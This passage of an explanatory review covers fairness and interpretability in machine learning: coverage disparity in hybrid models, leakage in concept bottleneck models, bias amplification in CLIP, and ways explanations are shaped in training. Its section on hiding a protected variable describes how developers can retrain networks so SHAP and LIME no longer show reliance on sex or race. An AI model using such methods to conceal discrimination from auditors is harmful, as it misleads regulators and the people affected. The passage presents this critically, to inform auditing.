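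Coverage disparity has the same form as the demographic parity gap, but it compares how often each group gets a readable decision, whatever the decision is. Suppose a hybrid assesses 100 men and 100 women. Its rules decide 80 of the men's cases and 30 of the women's, and the hybrid as a whole labels 40 people of each sex high-risk. The coverage disparity is 50 percentage points and the demographic parity gap is zero. If the rules decided all 200 cases, the coverage disparity would be zero, but they could still label twice as many men as women high-risk.

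A coverage disparity matters in its own right if people benefit from getting a readable decision. That seems likely when they can contest the decision, as defendants often can, but Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether more coverage improves understanding.

Many hybrids can be about equally accurate and still send different people to the black box, so a disparity in one of them could be an accident. To allow for this, the team trained many models, using four training methods on three datasets: COMPAS, a US census dataset on income, and a newer one on employment with 208,358 people. For each method they tried ten settings that influence how many cases the rules decide. With each setting, they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 on random resamples of it, which makes 10,010 models per method. After removing duplicates, they sorted the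 models into four bins by the share of cases the rules decided. In each bin they kept only models whose training accuracy was within a 1% tolerance of a reference model's, and they measured coverage by age, gender and race on held-out people.

Coverage disparities were substantial in nearly every setting, and in several they came close to the maximum of 1.0. At that level, the rules decide almost every case in one group and the black box decides almost every case in another. On COMPAS, the rules in hybrids built with the HyRS method generally covered African-American defendants less often than defendants of other races.

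The disparities were usually largest when the rules decided between 25% and 75% of cases, partly because the share of cases the rules decide limits how large the disparity can be. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If the rules decide 10% of cases, the disparity can't exceed 20 percentage points, because even if all those cases came from one group, they would make up only a fifth of it. If the rules decide half of all cases, the disparity can reach 100 points. A small disparity in a hybrid that rarely uses its rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules treat groups evenly.

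Jabbar Zare and colleagues also looked at individuals. For each person they computed the fraction $f$ of the near-equally accurate hybrids in which a rule decides that person's case, and from it an arbitrariness score:

$$\text{ICA} = 1 - 2\left|f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The score is 0 if the hybrids all agree and 1 if they split evenly. It was also highest in the middle range. So for many people, whether they got a readable decision depended on which of several equally good models the designer happened to pick.

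### Limiting the disparity

Two of the four methods search systematically for the best rule list, and it is easy to add a limit on coverage disparity to such a search. Leaving out a small term that breaks ties, the search solves

$$\min_r\ \text{error}(r) + \lambda\,|r| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{coverage}(r) \ge C_{\min}, \quad \text{ICD}(r) \le \eta$$

where $|r|$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. One method chooses the rules after training the black box, so $\text{error}(r)$ is the hybrid's actual training error. The other chooses the rules first, so $\text{error}(r)$ is the lowest error the hybrid could reach with an ideal black box. The last condition is the new one. Whenever the search finds a better rule list, it checks the coverage disparity on the training data and discards the list if the disparity is above $\eta$. The minimum coverage $C_{\min}$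 prevents the search from meeting the limit by sending everybody to the black box.

With $\eta$ at 5 percentage points, coverage disparities fell considerably on held-out people too, for all three datasets. Accuracy fell slightly in some settings and rose slightly in others, and tightening the limit for gender on COMPAS to one percentage point hardly changed it. The rule lists sometimes grew slightly longer. The limit had no clear effect on the arbitrariness scores, which makes sense because it constrains group averages and not individuals.

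The limit often narrowed gaps in predictions as well, although the search doesn't take those gaps into account. The clearest figures are for gender on COMPAS, using the method that trains the black box first. Among models that use their rules for most cases, tightening $\eta$ from 25 points to 5 reduced the average demographic parity gap from about 22 points to about 16, and the average equal opportunity gap from about 25 to about 18. Both gaps here concern predictions of reoffending, which are unfavourable. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the improvement was modest, and some datasets and bins showed little or no consistent change.

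A limit on coverage therefore can't replace a limit on prediction gaps. It probably affects predictions most where the rules decide most cases, because changing who falls under the rules then changes many decisions. Jabbar Zare and colleagues haven't established what causes coverage disparities, but they suspect dataset-specific correlations between the input variables, the outcomes and group membership.

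Before anyone studied coverage, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that explanations can also be less faithful for some groups than for others. They measured the fidelity of surrogates, which is how closely their predictions match the black box's, for four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants. The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The fidelity of LIME, a popular method, was 21.4 percentage points below the average for the worst-served racial group. Surrogates that used fewer input variables were easier to read but often had larger gaps. Retraining the surrogates with more weight on difficult cases or small groups helped only in some settings. They also proved that the demographic parity gaps of the surrogate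 and the black box differ by the difference between the two groups' average imitation errors. If a bank replaced its model with a surrogate that overestimated men's chances by 3 points and women's by 1, the gap in men's favour would grow by 2 points.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids imitation errors because its readable part makes the prediction itself. The network first gives an image a score $c_j$ for each concept on a list. A final layer then computes a score for each possible answer $k$ as a weighted sum:

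$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j + b_k$$

Each term $w_{kj} c_j$ is one concept's contribution, so readers can see which concepts counted most towards an answer. For a photograph of someone frying food, these might be a stove, a kitchen and an oven. The design also seems good for fairness, because a list of objects and places leaves out faces and hair, which a model doesn't need in order to recognise what people are doing.

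The trouble is that the scores are usually graded. A yes-or-no answer to "is there a necktie?" conveys one fact. If two photographs contain no necktie but score 0.11 and 0.14 for it, the difference must come from something else in the pictures, possibly the person's face. Researchers say that a concept leaks when its score carries information beyond what the concept's name implies. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind of leakage by comparing the score $\hat{C}_j$ with the true label $C_j$. The concept leaks information about the task if

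$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. With gender in place of $Y$, the same inequality describes a concept that leaks gender.

An experiment with handwritten digits, described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), shows how leakage works. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts. If these are "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", and all ten digits are equally common, yes-or-no answers should give about 60% accuracy, because the model can classify the 4s and 5s but must guess on the other eight digits. Graded scores let the model do better, because a 9 resembles a 4 more than a 2 does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that graded scores carry this extra information even when the concepts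 are unrelated to the task.

Long concept lists make leakage worse. In "label-free" bottlenecks, which spare people the work of labelling images, a language model writes the list and CLIP scores each image against each concept. CLIP turns the image into a vector $v$ and the concept's name into a vector $t_j$, and the score is $c_j = t_j \cdot v$. Suppose that some direction $u$ separates images of men from images of women. If the list is long and varied enough, there are weights $a_j$ for which $\sum_j a_j t_j = u$, and therefore

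$$\sum_j a_j c_j = u \cdot v$$

The final layer can therefore reconstruct the gender signal from scores for kettles, beaches and whiteboards. A common version of CLIP has 512-dimensional vectors, so 512 concepts are enough to do this exactly if none of their vectors is a linear combination of the others. Training usually penalises large numbers of non-zero weights, which makes an exact reconstruction less likely but still allows an approximate one.

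Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much the concept names matter. Park trained several models to sort images into 100 categories after shuffling the concept labels, so that each image had another image's labels. A model that used the concepts should do no better than chance (1%). Two models with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1%, but a label-free bottleneck still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels. The test didn't involve gender, but a layer that lets through this much unnamed information can presumably let gender through too.

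*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is harmless, and that a model needs it when the concept list leaves out something relevant to the task, so designers can't simply block all leakage.

### Measuring how far a model amplifies gender

Researchers who want to find out whether leaked gender affects predictions need a measure that also works when a model isn't asked about gender. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed one. In that paper, "leakage" means how often a separate classifier, called an attacker, can guess a person's gender from labels alone, rather than anything about concept scores. Dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, is the attacker's accuracy given the true labels, such as "cooking". Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is its accuracy given the model's outputs. If men and women are equally common, an accuracy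 of 50% means that the labels reveal nothing about gender.

Subtracting one from the other directly would be unfair to the dataset or the model, because the model makes mistakes and the true labels don't. Wang and colleagues therefore add random errors to the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the model, and define bias amplification as

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

where $a$ is the shared level of performance. They tried this on ImSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities. The attacker was right 76.93% of the time with the model's outputs and 56.46% with the equally inaccurate labels, so the amplification was 20.47 points. Giving every activity the same number of men and women didn't help, and the amplification was 21.63 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may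 come to associate children with cooking, and because children appear with women more often than with men, it will predict cooking too often for women.

Bias amplification measures how much the outputs reveal about gender beyond what the activities reveal. It doesn't show whether the model is wrong more often about women than about men. The adjustment for errors is useful, though, because a model can't get a good score merely by becoming less accurate.

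### Whether the bottleneck reduces gender bias

Tong, Salaun and colleagues used this measure to test a label-free bottleneck in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (March 2026). Their dataset was 20,792 ImSitu photographs of people doing 200 activities. Men and women were about equally common overall, but within an activity the more common gender made up 61.54% of the images on average. GPT-3 wrote the concepts, and 1,976 remained after the team removed long names, near-duplicates and concepts too similar to the activities. The team then removed concepts that matched no images well. Most of the concepts were objects or places, such as a soccer ball or a beach.

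For comparison, the team trained an ordinary classifier directly on CLIP's image vectors, with no concepts. They also tested CLIP without any further training.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Ordinary classifier | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Ordinary classifier, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
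| Bottleneck, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Bottleneck with concept filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Bottleneck with concept filter, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

These amplification figures are much lower than the 2018 ones, probably in part because the attacker now gets only the predicted activity. In 2018 it got the model's graded scores for all the activities, which carry more information, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

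The bottleneck alone reduced amplification by only 0.49 percentage points compared with the ordinary classifier, and it lowered accuracy by 2.59 points. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but reported no error range for these figures, so the improvement could be noise. They suspected leakage, since few of the concepts were related to gender.

One photograph of frying shows how much the model relied on weak scores. The concepts that contributed most were stove, kitchen and oven. But 332 concepts contributed something, and the weakest 307 together had about as much influence as the strongest eight. When the team kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking". Anyone who read only the top of the list would have seen a sensible explanation that didn't account for the model's answer.

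The team's first remedy was to keep only the $k$ highest concept scores for each image and set the rest to zero. This filter, which doesn't need gender labels, reduced amplification to 7.84% and raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 43.35%. Smaller values of $k$ reduced amplification further but lowered accuracy, to 37.5% with 30 concepts. The usual way of simplifying the final layer, a stronger penalty on its weights, was far less accurate, at about 12% when an average of 31 concepts contributed.

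Removing suspicious concepts was less successful. To find them, the team trained a bottleneck to predict gender and looked at which concepts it weighted most. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" for men and "a blouse" for women, but "clay" and "a mat" were also among the top ten for men. The team also used a language model to pick out gendered concepts, which produced a list of 46. Removing concepts and retraining the model didn't reduce amplification. Tong and colleagues think the retrained model leaked gender through other concepts, and the algebra above shows why this is easy when the list of concepts is long. Zeroing the suspicious concepts in the finished model, without retraining, reduced amplification by 0.5 points for the 50 concepts from the gender predictor and by 0.3 points for the language model's 46. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

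Adversarial training worked best. A second network learns to guess gender from the main model's outputs, while the main model learns to recognise activities and make those guesses fail. This reduced amplification by 1.3 to 1.6 points in all three models the team applied it to, but it requires gender labels for the training images. Combined with the concept filter, it reduced amplification to 6.29%, which is 28% lower than the ordinary classifier's 8.68%, but accuracy was 1.41 points lower.

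Much of that improvement doesn't depend on concepts. Adversarial training alone reduced the ordinary classifier's amplification by 1.47 points, to 7.21%, compared with a 2.39-point reduction for the best bottleneck. The filtered bottleneck accounts for the other 0.92 points and was only 0.14 points less accurate than the adversarially trained classifier. Without the filter, the adversarially trained bottleneck also had lower amplification than that classifier, but was almost three points less accurate.

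Tong and colleagues argue that a bottleneck still has an advantage here, because people can see how adversarial training changed the weights and so learn where the bias came from. For frying, some changes were easy to interpret. Concepts closely tied to frying gained influence, and "a kitchen timer", which suggests cooking as much as frying, lost some. But some of the largest changes were to the weights of concepts unrelated to frying, and the concepts' names don't explain those changes.

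## Training a model to give particular explanations

Developers can also decide what a model's explanations should look like and train the model to produce them. For example, they might penalise a lending model whenever sex appears to influence its decisions. This penalty can narrow the gap between men and women, but it can also hide discrimination or affect the gap unpredictably, and the new explanations look equally good in all three cases.

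### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Most of this work uses feature attribution, which assigns each input variable a share of the model's output. ("Feature" here means an input variable, not a direction inside a network.) Gradient methods estimate a variable's share from how steeply the output changes when the variable changes slightly. Shapley values, which come from game theory, compare the output with what it would be if the variable took the value of a randomly chosen person. For a model $f$ with two input variables, $x$ and $z$, the Shapley value of $x$ is

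$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[f(x,z) - \mathbb{E}f(X',z)\big] + \big[\mathbb{E}f(x,Z') - \mathbb{E}f(X',Z')\big]\Big)$$

where $X'$ and $Z'$ are the random person's values. The first bracket is the effect of $x$ when the model also has the applicant's own $z$, and the second is its effect when $z$ is random too.

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of men with high salaries, 40% of women with high salaries and 20% of everyone else. Half of the applicants are men, and half of each sex have high salaries, so the overall approval rate is 40%. If the model already has the sex of a man with a high salary, adding his salary raises his chance of approval from 50%, the average for men, to 80%. If the model doesn't have his sex, adding his salary raises his chance from 40% to 60%. The Shapley value of his salary is the average of these increases, or 25 percentage points. The same calculation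 gives 15 points for his sex. The two values add up to 40 points, the difference between his 80% chance and the overall 40%. For a woman with a high salary, the values are +15 for salary and −15 for sex.

Shapley values always add up in this way. With many variables there are too many combinations to calculate, so analysts approximate the values, most often with a family of methods called SHAP. To rank the variables for a whole model, they average each variable's absolute Shapley values over many people. A low ranking for sex or race does not by itself show that the model is fair.

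### Hiding a protected variable

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, an early study of small neural networks, showed how easily a developer can exploit this assumption. They took trained networks and trained them further with a modified objective:

$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $n$ is the number of people in the training data, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of the protected variable $j$ for person $i$. The added term penalises the network if a slight change in the protected variable would change its loss. They set the term's strength, $\alpha$, to 3.

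They tested this on four datasets, about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, and checked the results with six explanation methods. In the income data, the average rank of gender fell from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME. Before retraining, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important variables for about 3,800 people, and afterwards for almost nobody. The protected variable also lost importance for people outside the training data.

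Accuracy on those people fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the variable. Dimanov and colleagues describe this as a small change, but the retrained networks also gave a different prediction for 7% to 19% of people. By six fairness measures, including the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, the networks became fairer for some variables and less fair for others, and stayed about the same for the rest.

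This is possible because a feature's attribution does not measure disparity between groups. Dimanov and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses four older people and one young person without using age. It accepts the two older people who deserve a good outcome and rejects the two who don't. It also rejects the young person, who deserves a good outcome, so the equal opportunity gap between the age groups is 100 percentage points.

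The retrained networks still used the protected variable. They were more accurate than networks trained with that variable held constant, and their output could change considerably when the researchers varied it. The penalty only makes the network insensitive to small changes around the values in the training data. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, the output can be flat near both values and change sharply between them. An exact Shapley value would reflect that change, because it directly compares the outputs at the two values, but Dimanov and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation.

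Other attacks conceal more. In one that *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduces, the model bases its decisions only on the protected variable, but SHAP and LIME attribute them to irrelevant variables. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes attacks that shift explanations away from protected variables without changing the outcome measures. It also cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, detecting such deception is computationally intractable.

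### Cancelling a protected variable's influence

A lender that really wants to stop using race might simply leave it out of the data. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, explain how this can move the influence of race onto other variables. Suppose loan officers have been setting interest rates by the rule $y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$, where $x_1$ is salary and $z$ is race, with positive values for white applicants. They ignore the applicant's postcode, $x_2$, but it has a correlation of $r$ with race. Salary is unrelated to both, and all the variables have an average of zero and the same spread. A regression that includes race will recover the officers' rule. One that leaves race out will learn

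$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

so people now get a better rate for living in a wealthier, whiter area. This resembles redlining, in which banks denied loans to racial groups on the basis of where they lived.

Grabowicz and colleagues instead train the model with the protected variable and cancel its influence afterwards. For each applicant, they average the model's output over the values that $z$ takes in the population:

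$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Z'} f(x, Z')$$

In the interest-rate example, race becomes a constant and postcode gets no weight. This averaging provably preserves the combined influence of the other variables. The finished model doesn't need anyone's race as an input.

The lender from the Shapley example can apply the same method to sex. Suppose now that 70% of the men and 30% of the women have high salaries, and that the lender wants a model that imitates its past decisions.

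| Model | Approval, high-salary men | Approval, high-salary women | Approval, low salary | All men | All women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sex | 80% | 40% | 20% | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| Trained without sex | 68% | 68% | 20% | 54% | 34% | 19 points |
| Sex averaged out | 60% | 60% | 20% | 48% | 32% | 16 points |

The model trained without sex gives high-salary applicants a 68% chance because most of them are men, whom the lender used to favour, so a high salary partly stands in for being a man. Averaging sex out removes this extra influence and narrows the gap further. But it also lowers the overall approval rate, so women do slightly better under the model trained without sex.

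The last 16 points of the gap come entirely from salaries. If the salaries reflect discrimination, Grabowicz and colleagues would have the lender first correct them by the same method, but that requires a model of how employers set salaries.

In their experiments with logistic regression, averaging out the protected variable gave a smaller demographic parity gap than dropping it when the simulated decisions had discriminated directly. On real data about reoffending, credit and income, most of the established fairness methods they tested achieved a smaller gap than averaging did. Those methods either used the protected variable or changed the influence of variables correlated with it, and some were much less accurate. Averaging therefore suits a lender that must not treat otherwise identical people differently, but some of the other methods are better for a lender that mainly wants equal approval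 rates.

### Penalties that narrow gaps

Newer studies have used penalties on explanations to reduce disparities. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, match each person with the most similar person in the other group and penalise differences between their attributions:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert e_1^{(i)} - e_2^{(i)}\right\rVert_1$$

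where $e_1^{(i)}$ and $e_2^{(i)}$ are the attributions for the two people in pair $i$. In tests on one simulated and six real datasets, this penalty also improved demographic parity. When the data favoured one group, training directly for equal outcomes had a different effect on the explanations. It made the model favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the bias in the data. Equal outcomes can thus come from a model that treats similar people differently.

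Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested a penalty like Dimanov and colleagues' on language models that detect toxic comments. They penalised attributions to words that identify a person's race, gender or religion. The penalty consistently reduced differences between groups in how often the models missed toxic comments, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

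They think their results differ from the 2020 ones because they chose the penalty's strength differently. Dimanov and colleagues had tuned their method for accuracy, whereas the new team tried several strengths and kept the model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on separate data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from measuring disparities and picking a good model rather than from the penalty. The new team also picked a separate model for each fairness measure, so the results don't show that any one model improved on all of them.

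Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, worked out how gaps in attributions relate to gaps in outputs. They studied image classifiers whose last layer adds up the contributions of the numbers in an internal vector. Among people with the same true diagnosis, let $\Delta^{\text{out}}$ be the difference between one group's average score and the overall average, and let $\Delta_k$ be the corresponding difference in the contribution of the $k$-th number. Then

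$$\Delta^{\text{out}} = \sum_k \Delta_k, \qquad \left|\Delta^{\text{out}}\right| \le \sum_k \left|\Delta_k\right|$$

If one contribution raises a group's average score by 3 and another lowers it by 2.9, the output gap is only 0.1. A penalty on the output gap alone would therefore be small, but a penalty on the sum of the absolute differences, which is 5.9, would be large.

The team added the second kind of penalty to three existing fairness methods and trained 960 models. Some were trained to detect skin cancer in photographs, with gender as the protected variable, and others to detect glaucoma in eye scans, with race as the protected variable. The team measured the equalised odds gap, which is the larger of two differences between groups, the difference in the rate of correct positive diagnoses among ill people and the difference in the rate of false alarms among healthy people. At similar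 accuracy, the extra penalty reduced this gap by between 9.0% and 38.7%. The largest reduction, for skin cancer, was from 5.99 to 3.67 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The team used the test data to choose the best of 25 settings for each combined method, but the best of only five for each original method. A larger set of models is more likely to include one that looks fair by luck. In a separate comparison that used all the settings at a fixed decision threshold, the extra penalty also did better in all six cases, but by only 1.5% to 10.6%, and the combined methods had more settings there too.

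### Training for fairness or for rationales

Developers can also build a language model that has to select its evidence, instead of penalising its explanations. One network picks out a few words or paragraphs, called a rationale, and a second network makes the prediction from those alone. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) tested three rationale extractors and five fairness methods to see whether improving fairness would also improve explainability, and vice versa.

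They used two tasks. In one, the model had to identify the profession of medical workers from 10,000 short biographies, and the groups were men and women. In the other, it had to predict which human right a state had violated in 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the groups were cases against Eastern European states and cases against other states. They measured performance by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. They also measured how much of a reference rationale each model recovered. People wrote the reference rationales for 100 of the biographies, while those for the court cases were extracted automatically.

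| Task and training | F1, worse-off group | Gap between groups | Reference rationale recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, ordinary training | 85.5 | 2.0 | 52.0% |
| Biographies, five fairness methods | 82.5–85.6 | 1.0–4.2 | 45.5–49.4% |
| Biographies, three rationale extractors | 81.8–82.4 | 1.7–3.1 | 44.3–50.7% |
| Court cases, ordinary training | 83.1 | 0.2 | 48.8% |
| Court cases, four fairness methods | 80.6–84.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 49.2–50.5% |
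| Court cases, three rationale extractors | 80.8–82.6 | 0.6–2.5 | 50.9–57.1% |

Gains in recovering the reference rationales and gains in fairness didn't go together. On the court cases, the extractors recovered more of the reference rationales, but the worse-off group's F1 fell and the gap widened. On the biographies, one extractor narrowed the gap from 2.0 to 1.7 points, but only because it did worse for both sexes. The fairness method that halved the gap on the biographies recovered less of the reference rationales than ordinary training did.

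Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few methods, several of which didn't improve the property they were meant to improve. The results better support the claim that developers can't expect training for one property to improve the other.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) found that a more accurate language model's explanations still matched human ones noticeably better for some demographic groups than for others. These gaps narrowed substantially only when the training targeted them directly.

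### How fairness constraints change explanations

Making a model fairer can also change its explanations unintentionally. Grabowicz and colleagues saw this in simulated data where one variable had no effect on the outcome. As they increased that variable's correlation with the protected variable, methods that limit disparities gave it more influence. This let the models rely more on another variable, which did predict the outcome, without exceeding the limit.

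In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) measured how a fairness constraint changes a model's explanations. They used three real datasets to predict urinary infections in young children, reoffending, and severe bleeding in heart patients on blood thinners. They trained four types of model with and without a constraint on the equalised odds gap between Black people and everyone else, and ranked the input variables by SHAP each time. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

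| Model | Infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost (a series of decision trees) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The constraint reduced the gap for reoffending from between 31 and 40 percentage points to between 3 and 7. The rankings for logistic regression hardly changed, while those for the neural networks changed most. The changes sometimes differed by race. In the neural network for infections, the correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for other children, so a doctor who had learned which symptoms most affected the old model's predictions would have more to relearn for Black patients.

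Anderson and Visweswaran mark many of the rankings as significantly different, but they test only whether the correlation can be distinguished from zero. The infection data have just seven input variables and the reoffending data nine, so even a high correlation can fail a strict test. They mark the random forest for infections even though its correlation is 0.93, so the size of the correlation is a better guide than the marks.

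Some of the reordering may also come from damage to the models. The neural network for infections detected 52% of them before the constraint and about 1% under it. This is an extreme case of levelling down, and the network's new ranking of symptoms is of little use. The network for reoffending lost nine points of accuracy. The models for bleeding kept their accuracy and most of their rankings changed little, but their gaps were already small.

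*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that a demographic parity constraint generally spread the Shapley contributions over more input variables, so that a few no longer dominated. But when those few were highly predictive, the constraint couldn't reduce their influence without making the model much less accurate.

### What an auditor can learn from attributions

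Attributions are most useful for finding suspicious decisions within one model. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues took 4,000 predictions about comments that mention race and sorted them by how much a gradient method attributed to the words for race. They then replaced those words with words for another race. The model's confidence changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with higher attributions and 0.09 points in the other half. Some attribution methods still worked after they had trained models to rely less on words for race. Methods based on a transformer's attention weights became much less reliable, especially when the training had penalised those weights. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the explanation method that the developer trained against.

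Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the words in a small sample of comments and measuring how the predictions changed. Attributions predicted gaps between groups' error rates on new data no better than chance, although measuring the gaps on a small sample didn't predict them either.

An auditor who has Shapley values for every variable can do better than checking only the protected one. Because the values add up to the output, the differences between two groups' average values add up to the gap between their average outputs. In the lender's model with sex averaged out, sex has a Shapley value of zero for everyone and salary accounts for all 16 points of the gap, so an auditor who checked only sex would find no gap. The auditor could also get the 16 points by subtracting one approval rate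 from the other, but with the Shapley values the auditor can trace the gap to salary and ask whether the lender is justified in using it.

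## Removing the attention heads of CLIP that are easiest to name

Researchers can name a network's attention heads after what they seem to respond to, then remove the named heads to see what happens. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) does this with CLIP and concludes that the heads with the most consistent names matter most for accuracy and also contribute most to social bias. Its evidence about accuracy is good, but its evidence about bias is much weaker.

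### How CLIP matches images with text

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. One transformer produces the image vectors and another produces the text vectors. Training pushes each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the others. For a batch of $N$ images $v_i$ and their captions $t_i$, the loss for the images is

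$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,v_i \cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises near misses. Training adds the same expression with images and captions exchanged.

CLIP can then sort images into categories without further training. To tell dogs from cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the text whose vector is closer to the image's. Faces can be ranked in the same way, by how close their vectors are to the vector for "a photo of a plumber". Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a plumber, so the ranking can only come from associations that CLIP learned from captions. Training strengthens any association that helps match images with captions, including stereotypes.

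Madasu and colleagues tested six models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP, an open version trained on public data. Each model's name gives its size (B for base, L for large), the width of an image patch in pixels and the source, so ViT-B-16-OpenAI is OpenAI's base-size model with 16-pixel patches.

### From descriptions to a score

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt designed an algorithm called TextSpan to describe in words what each attention head contributes to an image's vector. It starts with the vectors $c_i$ that a head adds for many different images $i$, and the vectors $r_j$ of a long list of candidate descriptions, restricted to the directions in which the head writes. It picks the description along which the head's output varies most:

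$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \ \mathrm{Var}_i\,(c_i \cdot r_j)$$

It then subtracts that direction from all the vectors and repeats the search. If a head mainly separates beaches from other places, "a photo of a beach" might be chosen first. After the subtraction, "a photo of the seaside" would explain little of the remaining variation, so the next description chosen has to be about something else.

Madasu and colleagues took five descriptions for every head in the last four layers of each image transformer. They asked ChatGPT to name the theme that the five descriptions share, after showing it five examples that they had labelled by hand. Other language models then judged whether each description fits the label. An early version of the paper, *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency*, used only GPT-4o, and the final version added Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. The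 Concept Consistency Score is the number of descriptions that fit:

$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\,[\,T_i \text{ fits the label of head } h\,]$$

A head counts as high-scoring only if all five of its descriptions fit its label. One head labelled "People" scored 5, with descriptions such as "Playful siblings" and "A photo of a man". A head labelled "Professions" scored at most 1 because its descriptions included Italian pizzerias, a motor race and a leg. Between 17% and 33% of heads scored 5, depending on the model.

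To check the judges, one of the researchers rated 50 descriptions by hand for the early version. These ratings agreed with GPT-4o's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 to 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Concept consistency score*, a summary by Thoughtworks, a technology company that took part in the research, reports agreement above 0.8 for the final version. So the judges apply a label much as a person would, but the labels themselves may be less reliable. The early version gives head 10 of layer 22 as an example of a high-scoring "Animals" head, but labels it "Colors" in the only list of high-scoring heads that includes it.

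### What the model loses

The team removed the high-scoring heads by setting their attention weights to zero, a form of zero ablation. In ViT-B-16-OpenAI, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, fell from 78.10% to 63.93%. On a harder task, recognising which of 211 countries a photograph shows, it fell from 22.81% to 10.72%. Removing the heads that scored 0 or 1 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 76.44%.

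That comparison was uneven, because this model has ten high-scoring heads and only four low-scoring ones. The final version of the study therefore removed equal numbers of each, and removing the high-scoring heads still caused a much larger loss. It also removed equal numbers of random heads from outside the high-scoring group, which caused only minor losses on average over five draws. This is close to a matched random control, and it is good evidence that the high-scoring heads matter more than others for recognising images.

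In ViT-B-16-LAION, however, removing six low-scoring heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points, while removing thirteen high-scoring ones lowered it by 3.9. The large models also lost less accuracy than the base ones on most tasks. Thoughtworks reports that large models have less duplication of heads for the same concept, so duplication doesn't explain their smaller losses. It seems more likely that large models spread a concept over many heads, so removing the heads named after the concept leaves much of it in place.

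The heads' names predict some of the damage from removing them. When the team removed only the location heads from ViT-B-16-OpenAI, country recognition fell to 14.09%, a drop that accounts for most of the loss from removing all ten. Removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

### Race and gender among the closest matches

To measure bias, Madasu and colleagues looked at which images CLIP matches most closely with prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist". The prompts don't mention race or gender. Some of the images came from FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age.

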